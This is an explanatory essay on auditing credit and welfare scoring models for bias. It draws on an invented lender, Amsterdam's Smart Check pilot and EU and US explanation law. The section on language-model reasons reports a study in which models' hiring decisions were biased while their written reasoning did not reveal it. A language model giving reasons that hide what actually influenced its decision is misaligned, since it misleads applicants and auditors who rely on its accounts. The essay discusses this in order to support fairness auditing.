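Freiesleben and colleagues argue that more information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the model estimates probabilities perfectly. That is true if the lender approves applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but not for every cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 86% and every applicant appears to have a 90% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 10% of its decisions are wrong. It then learns that half the applicants have a 100% chance of repaying and half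 have an 80% chance. It now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, so 40% of its decisions are wrong. It still saves money, because a default costs it much more than a lost customer.

Freiesleben and colleagues think people in the European Union may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view. The researchers acknowledge that training many models and answering every submission could be expensive, and that letting applicants query a model might expose trade secrets.

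They accept the decision-maker's own standards and set discrimination aside. But a refusal can follow correctly from an accurate record and still be unfair because the model uses a proxy for group membership. An error the model makes on a case similar to the applicant's is more useful to an auditor than to the applicant. It may not be enough to overturn one refusal, but similar errors around many members of group B would be a good reason to test how the model treats that group.

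### Did the model create the inequality?

For the invented lender, years at the address account for 60 points of the gap between groups A and B. That figure would be the same under two very different histories:

| Why short stays go with more recorded defaults | What is wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff called in debt collectors sooner for members of B, who tend to have short stays | The records | Correct the labels and retrain the model |
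| Landlords evict members of B more often, and the cost of moving makes it harder for them to repay | The housing market | Change housing policy, or stop using the predictor or the score |

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, propose a framework for telling these situations apart. It draws on a classification of biases by the mathematician Paola Lopez and asks three questions:

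1. Does the explanation show that the decision relies on an identity category, such as gender, or on a proxy for one?
2. If so, does this use misrepresent reality?
3. If it does, is that a result of structural inequality?

If all three answers are yes, the bias is "socio-technical", meaning that inequality has distorted the data and developers can correct the system. If the answer to the second question is no, the bias is "societal", meaning that the system accurately reflects an unjust situation. If reality is misrepresented for a reason other than inequality, such as outdated records, the bias is merely technical.

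The paper connects this to the philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between recognition and redistribution. Addressing socio-technical bias requires recognising that a system has misrepresented a group, which may support a legal claim, whereas addressing societal bias requires changing how a society distributes resources.

Two invented explanations show how the framework works. In the first, a technology company tells a rejected job applicant that one of the three main reasons was having attended an all-female college. This is an obvious proxy for gender, and Fahimi and colleagues blame training data with too few women, which they would rebalance. In the second, a bank tells someone that one reason for a low credit score was not having a real estate loan. The reader has to know that women have historically owned less property to recognise this as a possible proxy for gender. Fahimi and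 colleagues call this bias societal because they consider property a legitimate sign of financial reliability.

The framework shows which questions an explanation leaves unanswered. A list of influential predictors can help with the first question, but the second requires outside evidence, such as data on whether people with short stays repay less often when staff apply the same definition of default to everyone.

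Fahimi and colleagues admit the distinction is hard to maintain. The hiring data contained few women because few women worked in technology, so one could equally say the system accurately reflected an unequal labour market. The classification depends on whether "reality" means who held the jobs or who was qualified for them.

Calling a bias societal also does not excuse the organisation that uses the model. The organisation may still have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, and it can change what it does with the predictions. For example, Austria's public employment service designed a model that predicted lower chances of finding work for women, people with care responsibilities and citizens of non-European countries. The service planned to support only people with medium chances, which would have withheld help from those the model rated lowest. It could instead have used the same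 predictions as a reason to give them more help.

### Reasons written by a language model

Some organisations now ask language models to assess applicants and explain their decisions in ordinary sentences. Unlike attributions, which are calculated from the model's scores, these explanations are more text that the model generates, and nothing guarantees that they describe what influenced the decision.

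Suppose the invented lender submits 1,000 applications to a language model twice, first with names common in group A and then with names common in group B. Everything else stays the same. The model approves 500 applications with the A names and 440 with the B names. Each refusal cites a true fact, such as a short stay at an address, and none mentions the name. Someone who read only the refusals would find nothing wrong, but the names changed the decision in about 60 cases.

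*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested several commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on hiring decisions. Simple instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in earlier, artificial tests, but they failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

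The models could infer people's demographics from cues such as their college, and their written reasoning did not show the bias. An employer who checked that reasoning for discrimination would have missed the bias. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the size and direction of the bias may differ today.

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by finding and neutralising the internal signals that corresponded to race and gender. This requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can submit applications can run the name test. Language models may give different answers to the same application, so an auditor should also submit some applications twice with the same name to learn how much the decisions vary by chance.

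Written reasons can be useful evidence in such a test when they are compared across many applications, because a single explanation could not show a difference in treatment. If the model cites a short stay as a reason for refusal in 300 applications with B names but in only 240 of the same applications with A names, it is probably judging short stays more harshly for applicants with B names.

### Explanations as leads for direct tests

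The best argument for explanations is that they help an auditor decide where to look. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) say in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that post hoc explanations often fail to diagnose unfairness, but they also list debugging and generating hypotheses among the tasks that transparency should make possible. A hypothesis drawn from an explanation can be useful even if it is unreliable, as long as somebody tests it.

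*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) compares four explanation tools on models trained on the COMPAS data. Judging by the coefficients of a logistic regression, being under 25 and being African American raised a defendant's chance of a high-risk label the most. Alikhademi and colleagues hoped this would prompt users to examine the data for bias. All four tools could identify influential predictors, but none could show how attributes a user had marked as sensitive affected the model's performance, so the user would have had to analyze that separately.

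For the invented lender, the explanations suggest that the points for years at the address may make group B's scores too low. The lender could test this by lending to 200 randomly chosen people from each group who score just below the cut-off. Suppose 140 people repay in B and 110 in A. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24, so people with similar scores repay at different rates in the two groups. The lender could then refit the model without years at the address to see whether the difference disappears.

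This test is expensive, since 150 of the 400 borrowers default. But it measures repayment directly, and its result does not depend on which explanation method led to the test. If the repayment rates had been about the same, the lender could have stopped suspecting that its scores underrate people in B near the cut-off, although the gap in approval rates would remain.

However, an explanation can give auditors leads only about what it shows. If it omits an influential predictor or describes group B poorly, an auditor may never think of the right test. Auditors therefore need to compare approval rates and error rates by group even when the explanations look harmless.

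## What can be found during development, and what only in operation?

Developers and operators have different evidence about whether a scoring model is fair. Before launch, the invented lender's developers can refit the model without the years-at-address variable, compare several candidate models and test each on past borrowers. But nobody has applied under the new model yet, so there are no refusals to explain or appeals to learn from.

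After launch, loan officers overrule some of the model's decisions. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the model refuses 290 in group A and 650 in group B. If officers then approve 60 of those refused in group A but only 20 in group B, the final approval rates are 77% and 37%, and the gap grows from 36 to 40 points. No test of the model alone could have revealed this, because the extra four points come from the officers' decisions.

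The evidence also changes once a model is in use. This year's applicants may differ from the borrowers in the training data. If the lender later retrains the model on its own loans, the new data will contain hardly anyone from B who had lived at their address for only a short time, because the lender refused those applicants based on the old model's scores.

| Fairness problem | Explanation most likely to expose it | Stage |
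|---|---|---|
| Biased labels or unrepresentative training data | A datasheet, and tracing the gap to training records | Development |
| A proxy that widens the gap between groups | Dividing the gap among the predictors | Development |
| A fairer model that is about as accurate | Comparing candidate models by error rates and group gaps | Development |
| A wrong entry in one person's record | A local attribution or counterfactual, read alongside the record | Operation |
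| Staff who overrule scores more often for one group | Situation testing on the final decisions | Operation |
| A change in who applies | Group gaps and average attributions, tracked over time | Operation |
| Refusals that distort later training data | Comparing the new data with a random sample of applicants | Operation |

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in actual use are comparatively rare. For example, a study of Germany's employment service used real administrative data but examined models that the service had not deployed. *Applied and Filtered* audits an operational public employment system, using five years of real decisions to look for disparities between groups and over time at each step of recruitment.

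### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tested a model carefully during development and still found new problems when it went live. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and avoid bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a mistaken flag can be distressing.

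Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate effect for each predictor, so people can see how each one changes the score. The model used 15 predictors, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

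In late 2021, city staff presented the model and its predictors to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates. The council objected to the model's use of year of birth, among other things. The developers then removed potentially discriminatory predictors, including age, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. People outside the team needed only a list of predictors to find this problem while it was still easy to fix. But in March 2022 the council also told the city to abandon the project, because it considered the model disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

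The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the benefit population. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective interpretation.

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of bias for this model:

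| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure depends on two things:

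false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that does not merit investigation

The table implies that 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones did not merit investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, it would have met its own criterion. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

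The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before launching a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Correcting the model

The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants and 400 of 1,000 Western applicants have the label "investigation-worthy". A developer can count each labelled non-Western applicant as 0.83 of a person and each labelled Western applicant as 1.25. Non-Western applicants without the label count as 1.25 and Western applicants without it as 0.83. Each group then has a weighted total of 500 people with the label and 500 without,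 so the model can no longer learn that the label is more common in one group.

Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, and the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. But the two groups now had a much wider gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the reweighted model put them at an even greater disadvantage. Only the journalists noticed this, because the city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

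Chouldechova's equation shows that a model generally cannot equalise every measure when base rates differ, but an inaccurate model can sometimes improve on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Five yes-or-no characteristics already produce 32 groups, and testing each one requires enough people in it.

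### What the live pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Both biases had reversed direction since the first test.

The formula had not changed after the reweighting, so its explanations would have been the same before and during the pilot. The reversal must have come from the people who applied, from the way staff judged the flagged cases, or from chance, which the published percentages do not rule out. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 points. With rates of 30% and 36.6%, it would run from about 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

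The model also flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because the training data contained far more "investigation-worthy" cases than the real population. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but this would not necessarily have removed the new biases.

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the pilot went. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that there were more investigations than before, and that the model was hardly better at identifying applications that merited one. Their account is better documented, because it uses the city's own counts of right and wrong flags, whereas the city's summary gives no figures.

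Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

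A pilot of this size could not show with certainty that the model did not discriminate. Requiring that certainty also held the model to a stricter standard than the city's caseworkers, who would take over again if the pilot stopped, even though the city's own analysis had found their decisions to be biased. Still, the model had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk, and the city learned this before coming to rely on it, whereas Rotterdam had relied on its own model for years.

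### Tracking the gap after launch

Amsterdam found the new biases because it kept measuring. A lender can do the same by recording the gap between groups at regular intervals and dividing it among the predictors each time. Suppose the invented lender keeps its formula for two years while its applicants change:

| | Contribution of income | Contribution of years at address | Gap in mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
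| At launch | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| After one year | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| After two years | 8 | 75 | 83 |

In the first year, the difference in average income grows from 2,000 to 5,000, while the difference in average time at an address shrinks from 4 to 3.2 years. The score gap stays at 68 points, so someone who tracked only that gap would miss both changes. By the end of the second year, the income difference is back to 2,000, but members of A have lived at their addresses five years longer on average. The lender could now ask why that difference has grown. One possible reason is that landlords have been ending more leases in the areas where members of B live.

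With a more complicated model, the lender should calculate Shapley values against the same reference applicants every time. Otherwise the attributions may change only because the reference applicants did.

Group gaps also vary by chance, and frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If the lender tests for a change every month at the usual 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. It can reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold or by waiting until a change has lasted several months.

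Approval rates and attributions are available immediately, but error rates are not. With a 24-month outcome like the one Bücker and colleagues used, the lender has to wait two years to learn how accurate this year's scores were, and even then it learns this only for the applicants it approved.

### Learning from appeals

An appeal can reveal a fault that no developer would have found, such as the zero that the lender's staff entered for years at the address when someone had moved from abroad. Each appeal concerns one record, though, and a clerk who corrects it may not realise that hundreds of others have the same fault. The lender has to pool its appeals to see a pattern:

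| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 290 | 650 |
| Appeals | 60 | 80 |
| Appeals the lender upheld | 12 | 32 |
| Upheld, out of all appeals | 20% | 40% |
| Upheld, out of all refused applicants | 4.1% | 4.9% |

Appeals from group B succeed twice as often, which suggests that the lender makes more mistakes about applicants in B. This isn't visible in the last row because only 12% of the refused applicants in B appeal, compared with 21% in A. Members of B may know less about their rights or find it harder to get documents.

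But the 40% could also be misleading. If people in B appeal only when they have a very strong case, their appeals will succeed more often even if the lender makes mistakes equally often in both groups. Repayment rates are an unreliable test of discrimination for the same reason. To compare how often it wrongly refuses people in each group, the lender could check the records of 100 randomly chosen refused applicants from each, whether they appealed or not.

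The reasons appeals succeed matter as well as the number that do. If 25 of the 32 successful appeals in B involve the same false zero, the lender can search its database for everyone else with that error and rescore them without waiting for them to complain.

### Auditing from outside

Outsiders can test a live model by submitting cases and recording its decisions. The simplest method is to submit realistic applications from each group and compare approval rates. For the invented lender, estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points would take about 670 queries per group. The result would not show where in the population the gap arises.

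An auditor who chooses queries carefully needs fewer of them. Suppose an applicant with an income of 34,000 and no late payments could have lived at their address for between 0 and 20 years, and the auditor knows that a longer stay never counts against an applicant. The auditor tries 10 years (approved), 4 (refused), 7 (approved) and 5 (approved). These four queries settle the decision for every whole number of years in that range. But an auditor who repeats this for enough incomes and payment records will have copied the lender's formula, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

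Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, developed a method that tries to avoid both problems. They measure unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups:

μ = max over i, j of (mean of h in group i − mean of h in group j)

Here h is the model's output, such as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If a lender approved 71%, 50% and 35% of applicants in three groups, μ would be 36 percentage points. The measure also records which group the model favours.

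The auditor learns "bias probes" instead of reconstructing the model. These are simple functions that describe how the model treats one group relative to another. The auditor starts with a pool of realistic cases and uses the model's previous answers to choose the most informative next query. At the end, it reports an estimate of μ and the parts of the population where the disparity is large. For the invented lender, the report might single out applicants with average incomes, because length of stay is most likely to decide their applications.

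Ajarra and Basu also prove that it is computationally hard to choose a limited set of these comparisons that would identify the full model. An auditor can therefore estimate the gap accurately even when several models would fit the answers.

A dishonest model owner could recognise an audit and answer more fairly than usual. Ajarra and Basu offer a version of their method that still works if the owner falsifies each comparison with probability below one half. It would not help against a lender that sent every suspected test case to a second, fairer model. An auditor would need to compare the answers with decisions that real applicants received to catch that.

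The method measures only differences in outcomes, so it cannot show whether a gap reflects real differences in risk. To find that out, an auditor needs records of what happened to people. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records with the journalists, so the city ran their tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics, for the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports considers this a possible template for other audits. The arrangement requires trust, however, because the city could have supplied false numbers. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results.

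### What applicants can demand in Europe

An applicant in the European Union who wants an explanation can use several overlapping laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in a case about SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company relies heavily on it.

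In February 2025, the court ruled on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given her a poor score, although a score she later obtained showed very good credit standing. When she asked how the agency had calculated the poor score, it cited trade secrets. According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill et al., 2025), the court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

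The court added that a complex formula alone would not be a sufficient explanation, but that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the judges had local, counterfactual explanations in mind.

A German court in Bayreuth issued a more detailed order in 2025, requiring a credit agency to disclose the weight of each piece of data and what the score would have been without it. "Without" is ambiguous. For the applicant whom the invented lender refused, replacing the three years at the address with the average of six raises the score from 489 to 534, which is enough to qualify, while replacing them with zero lowers it to 444. An agency could comply with the order using either calculation and give opposite impressions of whether the short stay hurt the applicant.

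Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, if a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, that person can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask a human to review the decision. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

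Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates another right to an explanation. When an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a significant decision about someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that credit applicants must therefore use the Consumer Credit Directive. Bauer and colleagues see Article 86 as a safeguard for cases that other laws miss. It could matter more for welfare applicants, whom the directive does not cover.

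Górski also objects that technical explanations are not enough and that people need a justification, meaning reasons that would hold up under legal and social norms. The invented lender could explain a refusal by listing the applicant's points, but to justify it, the lender would have to defend awarding 15 points for each year at an address.

### The AI Act's duties and its rules on sensitive data

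The AI Act also requires organisations to check high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. It divides the work roughly between development and operation. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the duties. Providers, the organisations that develop a system, must manage risks, examine their data, document the system and give its users enough information to interpret the results. Deployers, the organisations that use it, must assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs and tell people when it affects a decision about them. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. If they discover a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

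These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring. An October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms the new date and cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that October, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

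Checking for bias often requires data that organisations are reluctant to hold. The GDPR treats racial or ethnic origin, religion and health as special categories and generally forbids companies to process them. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. As passed in 2024, it allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data only if they met several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
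- The provider limits access, protects people's identities and does not pass the data on.
- It records why it needs the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

The 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for this kind of testing, according to Orrick, but the use of the data must still be "strictly necessary" (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Age and sex are not special categories, so a lender can test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. It has to meet the stricter conditions to test whether scoring applicants on years at their address disadvantages an ethnic minority.

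### The position in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender can choose the predictors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. With either method, the invented lender would probably name a short stay at the current address. The reason would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn that members of B lose far more points for short stays than members of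 A.

Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage applications. This makes group comparisons harder, so Blattner and colleagues had to estimate people's race from their names and where they lived.

Liability for disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral-looking practice, has lost federal support. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give it low priority in enforcement. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise it. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest.

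### Why individual rights rarely expose group bias

Most of these laws give affected people a local explanation, while organisations and authorities receive the information about the whole model:

| Who | What they can get | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the EU | How their own data led to their score, and a human review of a credit decision | Mostly local |
| Applicants in the US | The main reasons for their refusal | Local |
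| Organisations that use a high-risk system in the EU, from December 2027 | The developer's information on how the system works and how accurate it is | Global |
| Authorities in the EU, from December 2027 | Technical documentation and logs of a high-risk system | Global and local |

Suppose all 650 refused applicants in group B ask the invented lender for an explanation, and the lender truthfully tells most of them that they have not lived at their address long enough. Each applicant can see what reduced their own score, but not that the lender approves 71% of group A and 35% of group B, or that years at the address account for 60 of the 68 points between the groups' mean scores. Even an applicant who suspects discrimination has nothing to compare the explanation with.

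Laws can also require group comparisons directly. Since July 2023, as Lighthouse Reports notes, New York City has required a bias audit before employers can use AI to screen staff. A rejected job applicant does not have to start the audit or prove anything first.

Bauer and colleagues propose an independent intermediary to connect the two kinds of explanation. Lenders would give it their models, training data and documentation in confidence. It would send applicants a local report, with attributions and examples of changes that would have led to approval. It would give supervisors a global report on the most influential predictors and the model's performance for different groups. The intermediary would protect trade secrets and prevent lenders from choosing the explanation method, since they might otherwise choose reference data that makes a sensitive predictor look unimportant.

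It could also compare the reports it sends out. If short stays appeared in 80% of the explanations for refused members of B but 45% of those for refused members of A, it would have found the suspicious predictor in much the same way as PreCoF, which compares counterfactual explanations between groups.

No such body exists, and setting one up would be difficult. It would hold a lot of sensitive data and need strong security. A public agency could compel lenders to cooperate but might be slow and short of experts. A private company paid by lenders would have a reason to please them. Under data protection law, a company that processes data on a lender's behalf also has to follow the lender's instructions, so it could hardly judge the lender's model independently. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the company and the lender could instead share legal responsibility for the data, although this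 would give both more obligations. They recommend starting with pilot programmes.
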